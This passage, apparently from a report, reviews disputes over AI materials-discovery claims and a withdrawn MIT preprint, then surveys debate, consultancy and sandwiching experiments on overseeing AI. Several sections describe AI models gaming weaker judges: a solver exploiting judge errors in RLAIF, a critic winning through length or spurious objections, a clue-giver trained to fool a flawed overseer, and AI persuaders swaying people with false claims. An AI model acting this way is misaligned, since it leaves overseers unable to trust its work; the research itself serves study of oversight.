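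Juelsholt argues that checking such values is essential to the peer review of any paper with a crystal structure, and that the zeros raise questions about how Nature reviewed this one.

### How far the refit settles the matter

Juelsholt warns that the new composition may be wrong too. Juelsholt could get realistic vibrations only by adding a correction for the measuring instrument, without knowing whether it was the right one. The critique says the MatterGen paper does not describe the instrument. The paper's supplement does name the model, a Rigaku SmartLab SE, but does not give the settings that would show whether the correction was right. Juelsholt recommends measuring the sample again.

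As a check, Juelsholt repeated the fit with the vibration held at several values. Even at 0.1 square ångströms, far below the fitted value, the tantalum share came out at 0.41, well above 0.33. The stated uncertainty is 0.02, but this does not include error from a wrong instrument correction. The lower chi-squared is weaker evidence than it looks, because the refit had more freedom to adjust.

The ratio of ingredients doesn't show which of the two fits is right. The team used two chromium atoms for every tantalum atom. Adding up the phases gives 2.1 chromium atoms per tantalum atom in the original fit and 1.8 in the refit, or 1.9 if the tantalum share is really 0.41. Both fits are close to the starting ratio.

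Referee 4's doubts about charge fit Juelsholt's account rather well. In TaCrO₄, tantalum at +5 and chromium at +3 balance the four oxygen ions exactly, so the known compound needs no chromium at +4, which is uncommon. In Juelsholt's composition, about a quarter of the chromium would be at +4, compared with half in the authors' formula. The authors found both kinds of chromium by spectroscopy, which is compatible with either composition. The referee noticed that the formula was strange but did not suggest that the powder might contain less chromium than the authors thought.

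Juelsholt overstates some of the critique. In the abstract, Juelsholt calls the product "identical" to the 1970s compound, but the critique's own fit puts the tantalum share at 0.43, between the predicted 0.33 and the known 0.50. Juelsholt also claims in the title that MatterGen predicts compounds from its training data. That data did contain three ordered versions of TaCrO₄, but the disordered 1972 structure was instead in the collection used to check novelty, and TaCr₂O₆ has a different formula from all four.

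Among the published predictions, Juelsholt could identify only TaCr₂O₆ and some iron-based oxides as previously reported compounds, and Zeni and colleagues had already described the iron-based oxides as probable versions of known disordered crystals. The case therefore does not show that most of MatterGen's predictions are old. Juelsholt calls MatterGen promising and praises the team for making everything public.

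Juelsholt did not contact the MatterGen team before publishing. The journal's page for the article and the page for the preprint, *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (2026), show no reply from the team, and web searches found no response from Microsoft. The team's view of the zero vibration is therefore unknown.

### Can a new composition in a known series be new?

The best available defence of the novelty claim is already in the supplement, where Zeni and colleagues said they would count different proportions of the same elements as different materials. Juelsholt accepts that nobody had reported the exact composition TaCr₂O₆.

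By the critique's standard, a new composition in a series can be important if nobody has explored that part of the series, or if its exact composition gives it a valuable property. TaCr₂O₆ fails the first condition because the rutile series was already known to run from roughly 65% tantalum to pure chromium dioxide.

On the second condition, Juelsholt cites a published bulk modulus of 181 GPa for TaCrO₄, against at most 169 GPa for the new sample, and treats this as a failure to predict the harder material. That criticism is unfair, because the target was 200 GPa, not the highest possible value, and the team had filtered out known structures. But the comparison does weaken the case that the new composition is useful. If the two measurements are comparable, someone who wanted a material near 200 GPa would have done slightly better with the compound from the 1970s.

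Another weakness of the lenient definition is that a synthesis that misses its target could produce a new material by accident. If Juelsholt's fit is right, the team made Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂ instead of the composition that MatterGen proposed. That material might also count as new, because its tantalum share is about 14% below that of TaCrO₄, which is outside the 10% limit. In a series where the composition varies continuously, almost any imprecise experiment could do the same.

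TaCr₂O₆ was new by the authors' stated rule, but that rule is too lenient to support a claim of discovery. The compound is still a fair demonstration that MatterGen can propose a plausible oxide with roughly the requested stiffness. It is doubtful whether anyone has made that oxide in the proposed proportions.

### What carried over from the earlier critique

Referee 3 took one argument, about disorder, from Leeman and colleagues. MatterGen's authors built a test for it, applied it to all their results and published lower numbers. They also warned in the main text that some of the structures they counted as different might be alloys of the same elements in different proportions. On this point, the earlier critique had the effect Leeman and colleagues would have wanted.

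But Leeman and colleagues' points about solid solutions and about checking a powder against known materials had much less effect on the review. No referee asked about the 10% limit, and none commented on the fit for TaCr₂O₆, which the supplement describes as excellent.

The MatterGen paper tested eight alternative structures against the pattern, much as Leeman and colleagues had recommended, choosing them from compounds on or near the calculated convex hull. These included TaCrO₄ in a different crystal structure, both ordered and disordered, but not the disordered rutile version that chemists had already made. To notice the omission, an expert had to know that this version existed or look up tantalum–chromium oxides in the ICSD. Referee 4 had found the same kind of omission for Cr₂MoO₆, one of the failed targets, but did not raise it for the successful one.

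The error was easier to miss because the experiment was added in answer to referee 3, after the first three referees had set out their main objections. Referee 2 welcomed the experiment as added value. Only referee 4 examined the chemistry in detail, in seven short comments over two rounds. By the second of those rounds, the team had told the editor that their data release included the diffraction measurements. Juelsholt later found that the settings file the team had posted online had the atomic vibrations set to zero, which anyone who knew that atoms must move could have noticed.

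## The withdrawn MIT paper on AI and materials research

Juelsholt could refit the diffraction pattern of MatterGen's powder because the team had posted its measurements online. In November 2024, a doctoral student at MIT posted an economics preprint about AI and materials discovery that described an experiment at an unnamed company. Outsiders could not inspect the company data it used, and the people who praised it most were economists. Six months later, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research.

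### The claimed experiment

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described an AI tool that a large US company had supposedly introduced to 1,018 scientists in its materials laboratory. Like MatterGen, the tool was a diffusion model that proposed compounds to match requested properties. According to the preprint, the company randomly assigned 221 research teams to three waves, which received the tool about six months apart, starting in May 2022.

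The staggered start matters because teams still waiting for the tool can serve as a comparison group. The main equation was

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + ωₜ + δDᵢ,ₜ₋ₗ + εᵢₜ,

where yᵢₜ is the output of team i in month t. The term αᵢ allows for teams that always produce more, and ωₜ for months that are better for everyone. D switches from 0 to 1 when a team receives the tool, l is a delay that gives it time to work, and ε is the unexplained remainder. If the company really assigned the teams at random, δ measures the effect of the tool.

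Toner-Rodgers reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. The most productive tenth of scientists reportedly increased their discoveries by 81%, while the bottom third gained little. He explained this gap by saying that the AI had taken over most of the work of thinking up compounds, leaving scientists to judge its suggestions, and that only those with enough expertise did this well. He also reported a survey in which 82% of scientists said they had become less satisfied with their work.

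A material counted as discovered once the laboratory added it to an internal database of compounds it considered fit for products. The preprint also cited Cheetham and Seshadri's critique of GNoME as evidence that AI suggestions need expert evaluation. Readers who had followed that dispute would have found this claim familiar and believable.

### Who praised it, and why

Lahart's Wall Street Journal article, *New Study Shows AI Made Some Workers More Productive*, quoted two prominent MIT economists praising the work. Daron Acemoglu, a 2024 Nobel laureate, called it "fantastic", and David Autor said "I was floored". Acemoglu expected AI to worsen inequality and do little for productivity, while Autor hoped for the opposite. The preprint contradicted half of each view by reporting a large rise in productivity and a wider gap between scientists. This may have made the result more credible, because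 people often trust a result more when it is inconvenient for the person endorsing it.

Acemoglu and Autor were not independent judges, because both were thanked in the preprint for their guidance. They were well qualified to assess a randomised trial of a workplace technology, but not to say whether a laboratory could measure the novelty of its crystals as the preprint described.

Their praise reached more people than the details of the study did. In January 2025, Daniel (2025) reported in *Will AI help or hurt workers?*, an item on an MIT news page, that both had "raved" about the research. The European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service also referred to the paper, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. Readers with no direct knowledge of the work could reasonably have assumed that someone at MIT had checked the data.

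The author had submitted the paper to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading economics journal. He said on his website that the journal had invited him to revise and resubmit it, according to *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a post on the blog The BS Detector by a writer trained in materials science. If the journal did invite him, the paper had passed at least one round of editorial judgement.

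### The doubts and MIT's statement

Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, emailed Acemoglu and Autor on 5 January 2025 to question the paper's academic integrity. Dugan and Lahart report his reasons in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a Wall Street Journal feature from November 2025. Elkan had led machine-learning teams at Amazon and thought the tool sounded too good for its supposed date. He also knew of only two US materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and couldn't see why either would keep such a success secret. His doubts required knowledge of what AI could do in 2022 and of who employs materials scientists, but not of crystallography.

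According to The BS Detector, Robert Palgrave, an early critic of the A-Lab, was also sceptical when the preprint appeared, mostly because the novelty of a material is hard to define. That objection would have applied equally to an honest study, because it concerned what the numbers meant and did not address whether the experiment had taken place.

Acemoglu and Autor took their concerns to MIT, which began a confidential review in early February. On 16 May, MIT published a statement, *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), saying it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the veracity of the research. It added that the author was no longer at MIT. In the same statement, Acemoglu and Autor said that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion.

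MIT did not say what its review had found, citing student privacy law and its own policy. It referred to "misconduct" but did not describe any, so its statement does not show whether the author invented the data, altered real data or obtained data improperly.

Dugan and Lahart go further and write that he appears to have invented the whole study. He did not answer their calls and messages, but they report that in May he told fellow students on WhatsApp that the data were real and that he had faked a data-use agreement after the company wanted to pull out. He called this "a huge and embarrassing act of dishonesty". Corning and 3M both told the Journal that they had not run the experiment or shared data with him.

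### The warning signs

The table lists the main signs that Elkan and The BS Detector named, with the knowledge a reader needed to notice each one.

| Warning sign | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|
| A company ran a huge trial on its own staff, then let one doctoral student publish the results without naming it | None beyond careful reading |
| Almost every result was clear and statistically significant, and even a round of lay-offs supported the theory | None beyond careful reading |
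| Over a thousand scientists worked on discovery alone, spread fairly evenly across metals, polymers, ceramics and biomaterials | Some knowledge of the industry |
| The tool seemed too capable for May 2022 | Machine learning |
| A single similarity score measured novelty across very different kinds of material | Materials science |
| The "quality" of a material meant closeness to target properties, with no account of durability, cost or ease of manufacture | Materials science |

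These signs vary in strength. An economist might use a crude measure of quality in good faith. The preprint applied the similarity score only to crystals, which it put at 64% of the materials, so the criticism of that score is less damaging than it first appears. But the novelty analysis covered 651 scientists, and only about 520 specialised in metals, ceramics or glasses. More than a hundred specialists in polymers or biomaterials must therefore have been making crystals that the author could compare with entries in the Materials Project. This is possible, since some medical implants are metal or ceramic, but a materials scientist would have wanted an explanation.

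Expertise was useful only if an expert read the paper. The BS Detector's writer saw the press coverage but didn't open the preprint at the time because the results seemed unsurprising.

Other problems were in the economists' own territory. To show that the random assignment had worked, Toner-Rodgers compared the three waves using the normalised difference,

d = |m₁ − m₂| / √[(s₁² + s₂²)/2],

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages in two waves and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations. Metals specialists made up 34% of each of the first two waves and 20% of the third. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no characteristic cannot be more than about 0.5, so d must be at least 0.14/0.5, or 0.28. The preprint gave 0.04. Chance could easily produce a gap of 14 percentage points when the third wave had only 41 teams, but the reported value of d is impossible.

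The preprint's table on material quality has similar errors. Four of the six estimates have the wrong number of stars, which show statistical significance. An estimate divided by its standard error should be above roughly 1.96 for significance at the 5% level and 2.58 at the 1% level. One estimate, 0.066 with a standard error of 0.032, gives 2.06 but has the stars for 1%. Another, 0.0014 with a standard error of 0.008, gives less than 0.2 but has the stars for 5%.

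It is also unclear which teams served as the comparison for the headline effects. Those effects referred to the last five months of the study, in 2024, when all three waves had already had the tool for more than half a year and no team was still waiting for it.

Working papers based on real data contain mistakes too, so none of these errors proves that the data were false. If the author was dishonest, reporting the errors to him might have helped him correct the tables and make the paper more convincing.

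### Arguing without the data

Debate is designed to work even when a speaker may be lying. The crystal disputes did not test this, because the two sides disagreed about what a powder contained and nobody doubted that the powder existed. In the MIT case, the main question became whether the claimant was honest, and an opponent would have had only the paper's text to work from.

A good opponent could still have asked for one small fact that the judge could check, such as the application number of a single patent filing. Toner-Rodgers reported 0.16 patent filings per scientist per year, which comes to about 160 a year for the whole group, or fewer if colleagues shared credit. US patent applications normally become public 18 months after filing, so many of those from the first year of the experiment should have been public by the end of 2024.

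When data are confidential, a false claim can survive even if an opponent asks the right question. The author could have refused to give a patent number by saying it would reveal the name of a company he had promised not to identify. An honest economist with a real agreement might have said the same. The judge in a debate could count withheld evidence against the side withholding it, but in economics that rule would also penalise legitimate research on confidential company data.

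A private check by an editor or a senior colleague would avoid this problem, as long as the claimant doesn't control the channel used for the check. On 31 January 2025 Corning complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, about the web address corningresearch.com. WIPO found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. Dugan and Lahart note that whoever controlled the address could have created emails or pages that seemed to come from Corning. They do not report that anyone did, but the possibility is reason enough for a judge to contact the company independently.

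Earlier versions of the paper would have given an opposing debater more evidence against it. Dugan and Lahart compared two drafts from 2024 and found that the reported number of teams in the experiment fell from 421 in April to 221 in September, while the share of ideas produced by AI fell from more than three-quarters to 57%. These changes could have an innocent explanation, such as a change in which teams the analysis included, but a debater would have had to defend them to the judge. Asked whether he had seen the April draft, Autor said he couldn't comment but called the questions "legitimate".

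### An investigation in place of a debate

Elkan's argument prompted what followed, but it could only show that the paper was improbable. Going further required the power to demand the raw data, the agreement with the company and an explanation from the author. MIT could ask for all three, but its review is confidential, so outsiders don't know which it obtained. In this case, the verdict came from an investigation rather than argument. The detailed critique in The BS Detector appeared on the day of MIT's statement and helped readers understand a decision that MIT had already made.

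MIT gave its verdict fairly quickly, a little over four months after Elkan's email, whereas the A-Lab paper's formal correction took more than two years. But readers have to take MIT's statement on trust, while in the A-Lab dispute they can examine the reasons on both sides. The main reason to trust MIT is that the verdict embarrassed the university and two of its best-known professors, so MIT had little reason to give it without strong evidence.

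The public had no warning during the review. On 5 March, a month after it began, the author presented the work at an online Materials Research Society workshop, this time to materials researchers.

MIT also could not withdraw the preprint itself. It understood that only the author could request this, and he had not done so when told to, so MIT asked the preprint server, arXiv, to mark the paper as withdrawn. According to an editor's note on The Atlantic's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025), a podcast episode about the study, arXiv removed the paper over doubts about the data and incomplete ethics-board requirements. The preprint had stated that an MIT committee approved the survey and had given an approval number, but an ordinary reader had no way to look the number up.

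The BS Detector suggests that public comments on arXiv would have exposed the paper sooner by bringing a materials scientist's objections to the economists who were discussing it. Such comments might well have prompted an earlier inquiry, but commenters would still have lacked the data. Economics professors at MIT have since discussed inspecting the raw data behind graduate students' papers, which would be a more direct remedy.

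## Controlled tests of debate with non-expert judges

Six months passed before MIT told readers not to rely on the preprint about AI and materials research. In a controlled experiment, researchers can tell at once whether a judge is wrong, because they choose questions whose answers they already know. They show some judges a debate and others a consultancy, in which a single expert argues for the wrong answer half the time. They then count how often each group is right. No one knew the answers in advance in the materials disputes, so the experiments are only indirect evidence of how well readers and editors judged them.

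### Stories the judge cannot read

The first experiments used questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story and the judge could not, so access to the text stood in for specialist knowledge. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested debates of one and two turns, with people as both debaters and judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, report that neither kind significantly improved the judges' accuracy. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

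Michael and colleagues had more success a year later with longer debates on the same collection of stories. Their 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. An average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. Judges could ask questions and end the session when they liked. They were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.04).

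The researchers scored each judge by

S = log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who answers 50% and leaves immediately scores −1, while one who is 99% sure of the wrong answer scores below −6. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89. In human consultancy they averaged −1.24, so they would have scored better by tossing a coin, even though they picked the right answer three times out of four. Their sessions were long, and some of their mistakes were confident ones.

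The advantage of debate disappeared when the AI model GPT-4 took the experts' role. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 argued badly for wrong answers. Judges of its consultancies were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. By comparison, human consultants who defended wrong answers fooled the judges 40% of the time. An opponent adds little if the judge can already see through a false case, so the GPT-4 result is weak evidence about the materials disputes, where the claimants were convincing enough to pass peer review at Nature.

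Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did get a clear gain from AI debaters on questions of the same kind. Their debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the one it rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. The researchers also varied how persuasive the experts were by changing the model or the number of versions to choose from. AI judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive but more accurate as debaters did, because the debaters improved most when defending the right answer.

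Khan and colleagues warn that their result depends on quotations the judge can trust. Without them, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right. Published diffraction patterns served a similar purpose in the A-Lab and MatterGen disputes, since both sides had to account for the same curves. The MIT preprint offered no comparable evidence. But a diffraction pattern is much harder to use than a sentence from a story. The judges in these experiments lacked only the text and could understand any line of it, while a journalist can look at an entire pattern and not know what it means.

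### Problems with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues tested that harder case in 2024, using AI judges that were mostly weaker than the debaters. In three of their nine tasks, the debaters could see an article that the judge could not. Debate beat consultancy on these tasks, and for all but the weakest judge it also beat unaided guessing, but giving the judge the article worked best. In the other six tasks, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was less able to work out the answer. Debate still beat consultancy, but it helped weaker judges only a little or not at all compared with answering on their own, and the weakest judge did worse with it on the text-only tasks.

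An editor who has the diffraction files but cannot interpret them is in much the same position, so the result is discouraging for using debate to settle scientific disputes. The result is also old, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that the models used had been trained far more on answering questions than on judging arguments.

The same study looked separately at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. These cases are closer than ordinary consultancy to a scientist publishing a sincere result. Judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. When an opponent also argued, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but rejected somewhat more of the right ones. In a materials dispute, this would mean doubting some genuine discoveries, and nobody could count them without an answer key.

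More recent work gives a better idea of when a critic helps a judge who can already see the evidence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong model solve programming and logic problems. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For each of the two possible verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", they computed

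F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of times the judge gave that verdict rightly, FP the number of times the judge gave it wrongly, and FN the number of times the judge should have given it and didn't. They then averaged the two scores, so a judge who approves everything does badly even if most solutions are correct.

Adding a critic raised the average by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of strong and weak models and made no measurable difference in the other two. In the three that improved, judges approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more right ones. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in those two pairings also did less checking of their own after the critic had responded, and summarised its disagreement as testimony. There were only five pairings, and the two problems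 always occurred together, so it is impossible to tell which mattered more.

In the materials disputes, the critics plainly knew more crystallography than journalists and most editors, but their claims were harder for non-experts to check. A judge of code can trace a counterexample through the program, but a reader who learned that 24 of the A-Lab's compounds had known disordered versions could do little except repeat it. The missing peak in the pattern for Mg₃NiO₄ was one of the few points readers could check on a chart.

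### How much the replies add

Unlike a consultancy, a debate gives the judge a case for the other answer and each side's replies to its opponent. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) separated these two features in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a small model to win debates about stories the judge could not read, trained another version of it as a consultant, and tested both on 433 questions with an AI judge.

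| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case | 68% |
| A case for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Both cases side by side, with no replies ("double consultancy") | 75% |
| A debate, with replies | 77% |

Hearing both sides accounted for seven of the nine points between consultancy and debate. The replies accounted for at most two, and even those may be due to training, because the debaters had trained against opponents and the consultants had not. During training, the debaters nearly doubled the number of words they quoted from the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. Single-turn debates, which left no room for replies, were as useful to the judge as two-turn debates.

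Other experiments with AI debaters also found no clear benefit from more back-and-forth. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates and measured no change. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one turn and three. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, letting human judges question the debaters did not make them more accurate.

The AI debaters may have been bad at refutation. Arnesen and colleagues could not tell whether their debaters failed to engage with each other or the judge failed to benefit when they did engage. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges rated the human debaters better than GPT-4 at answering their opponents, though only 2.5 against 1.6 on a five-point scale. A quarter of the wrong verdicts in the human debates came from judges who stopped after the first round, before either side could expose a false claim. This suggests that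 replies matter more when the debaters are good at them.

If the results for AI debaters carried over to journals, printing an independent expert's case beside the claimant's would give readers most of the benefit without waiting for a reply. Part of the A-Lab dispute fits this, because Leeman and colleagues' list of known disordered compounds was useful to readers before the A-Lab team replied. But the team's eventual reply, the 2026 correction, contained new fits to the original measurements and withdrew the claim of novelty. Debaters in the story experiments can only draw on a fixed text, while a scientist can answer a critic by going back to the laboratory. No experiment here measures how useful that kind of reply is.

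### Judges who already have an opinion

Few people already have opinions about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story, but readers of the GNoME announcement may well have had opinions about AI or Google. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* deals with prior beliefs directly. The researchers recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims that experts had checked against journal articles. The AI model GPT-4o argued both sides in 448 debates and one side in 448 consultancies, citing sources that the researchers supplied.

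The judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% over a debate and fell from 61% to 60% over a consultancy. Debate's final advantage over consultancy was 15 points among judges with mainstream views and 5 among sceptics, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). Debate raised accuracy by seven points in both groups. Its advantage was smaller among sceptics because consultancy also raised their accuracy, by five points, while it lowered the mainstream group's by seven.

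Debate mainly protected opinions that were already correct. Only 49% of judges who had started with the right answer kept it when a lone consultant argued against it. Judges who had started with the wrong answer corrected it at rates that did not differ significantly between debate and consultancy. Hearing a critic may therefore mainly help readers who have sound doubts about a claimed discovery to keep those doubts.

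A reader may also believe, correctly, that the claimant is usually right. Readers of *Nature* had some reason to think so in 2023, given the journal's record. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation in an experiment with 192 people. With the help of a language model, each participant answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban (an artificial language). Participants knew that the model was usually right, and it answered three of the four questions correctly. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers.

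Participants who had read both sides deferred to the model less. Recchia and colleagues measured this in log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability a participant gave to the model's answer. The average shift towards that answer was 1.07 for participants who had seen both arguments and 1.60 for the rest. For someone who started at 50%, these shifts would raise the probability to 74% and 83% respectively.

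Reading both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. It did not significantly improve accuracy overall. The two groups scored 73% and 69%, both below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer. Similarly, a critic could be very useful when a Nature paper is mistaken but make little difference to a reader's overall accuracy, because such papers are uncommon. In a second study, participants who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

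*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the subject matter of the materials disputes. Its questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each, and had no hidden text to quote from. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic, and each judge took part in only one session. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) but barely changed with consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

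The rise looks large partly because the debate group started below 50%. Judges who changed their answers at random would also have drifted towards 50%. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, so the 95% interval for their final accuracy is

0.576 ± 1.96 √(0.576 × 0.424 / 92),

or about 48% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Another group read a debate and then discussed it with other judges. Its accuracy went from 52% to 63% after the reading, and the discussion added nothing. For the two groups together, Carro and colleagues put accuracy after the debate at 61%, which is better evidence of a real but modest benefit.

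Combining independent votes worked better than discussion. When the researchers pooled the judges' separate verdicts and weighted them by confidence, the combined verdicts were right 65% of the time. This gives some support to editors' practice of collecting separate reports from referees who do not confer.

Some AI judges in the same study were less accurate after the debates. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about each topic, its accuracy fell from 13% before the debates to 8% after them. Without that instruction, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not significant.

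The table compares the final accuracy of human judges across these experiments.

| Experiment | Questions about | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | Hidden stories | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI experts | Hidden stories | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI experts | Hidden stories | 88% | 78% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, AI experts | COVID-19 | 70% | 60% |
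| Carro and colleagues, AI experts | Science and technology | 58% | 49% |

In four of the five rows, debate leads by nine or ten points, although the groups in the last row are too small to rule out chance. Final accuracy is much lower for the real-world topics than for the stories. The questions differ in difficulty, so no single cause explains the drop, but only in the story experiments did judges have both quotations they could trust and no prior opinions. The materials disputes are more like the last two rows. Even in those experiments, the researchers had settled on one right answer for each claim beforehand, whereas the A-Lab's critics and authors disagreed about what "new" and "successful" meant.

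### Critics trained to win

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI, and a critic trained to win may behave differently from one that was only told to argue. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested such training on mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the rewards. One model learned both to solve the problems and to argue that a given solution was wrong. A weaker judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

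Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's errors, so the judge's approval kept rising while the solutions got worse. With a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% against 72.6%, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the right answers themselves reached 77.3%, so the critic closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer with no answer key would not know when to stop training.

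The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs with no word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but left the critic too little room for complicated points. According to Kenton and colleagues, a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026 produced more accurate solutions but also a critic that won with spurious objections.

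Published critiques have no such limit. A list of faults as long as Leeman and colleagues' could sway an editor by its length, even if some items were wrong. Human critics are restrained in a way the trained critic was not, because other chemists can check their objections later and will remember the bad ones. That restraint works too slowly to help someone who reads a critique the week it appears.

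### Persuasion without accuracy

Khan and colleagues found that persuasive debaters help judges, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence that persuasion does not favour the truth in general. In its 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy questions, an AI or a human tried to change someone's mind. In the first study, 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. The AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In another study, an AI increased people's charitable donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

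The AI's advantage came from the number of claims it made. When the researchers held it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the human and AI groups, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Listeners were very bad at noticing false claims, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

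These conversations had no opponent and no verified quotations, and a policy position can't be checked against a known correct answer. They are therefore closer to consultancy, where Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive experts misled judges. They resemble the launch coverage of GNoME, which included no critics.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how long the effects lasted, which the debate experiments did not. They contacted the participants in the attitude studies again five to ten months later. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Cheetham and Seshadri's critique of GNoME appeared more than four months after the announcement. If opinions about crystals fade as quickly as opinions about policy, much of the announcement's effect on casual readers may have faded by then, and the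 critique's effect would not have lasted long either. But written references to a claim, like those to the MIT preprint in official documents, remain after opinions fade.

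## The A-Lab's automated analysis scored as a sandwiching experiment

In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts oversee a system and experts grade the result afterwards. Similarly, the A-Lab's software decided what each powder contained, and crystallographers later graded those decisions. One group gave the software 90% and the other gave it 3%.

### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2022. They needed questions that neither ordinary people nor an AI assistant could answer reliably alone. They took one set from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, many of which require specialised knowledge. The other set came from QuALITY and covered stories of roughly 5,000 words. Most educated adults can answer these questions after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, so the researchers gave participants only five minutes. The assistant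 received the full story but often made mistakes.

Five people worked on each set and could question the assistant however they liked. Participants in a sandwiching experiment are not supposed to get any help from experts, but the team relaxed this rule by showing them the right answer after each question so they could learn which ways of questioning worked. This probably didn't inflate the results much, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

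| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Assistant alone, simplest prompt | 57% | 59% |
| Assistant alone, best prompt | 66% | 67% |
| People with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the assistant, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90% | 94% |

The combined votes closed about half the gap between the assistant's best result and the expert estimate on the exam questions, and about 70% on the stories. These are good results for people whose only resource was an unreliable chat assistant.

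The participants were worse at knowing when they were right. With the assistant's help, their average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, overtaking their accuracy. The combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but it was right on only 81% of those. This is a serious weakness in an overseer, who outside an experiment has to decide when the work is good enough to use without being given the answers.

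The team also left out one person from each group, because these two scored 84% and 89% without help, higher than the assistant. Sandwiching only works if the overseers know less than the system.

### Overseers with deliberate flaws

Recchia and colleagues' 2025 experiment, in which people judged answers from a model that was usually right, had much the same form. Other researchers have replaced the human overseer with a simple program whose flaws they know exactly. In one such experiment, based on the word game Codenames, an AI model gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others, and the overseer predicts how well the clue will work. The overseer might ignore some of the words to avoid, and a version of the program without any flaws serves as the expert.

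A second model, trained as a critic, could point out a forbidden word that the partner would pick too early. This fully corrected the errors of an overseer that overlooked words. It did not help at all when the overseer misjudged how similar two words were, because that overseer also misjudged the criticism. The researchers then rewarded the clue-giver for scoring well with the flawed overseer and badly with the flawless one. The clues became much worse, but the flawed overseer's score barely changed.

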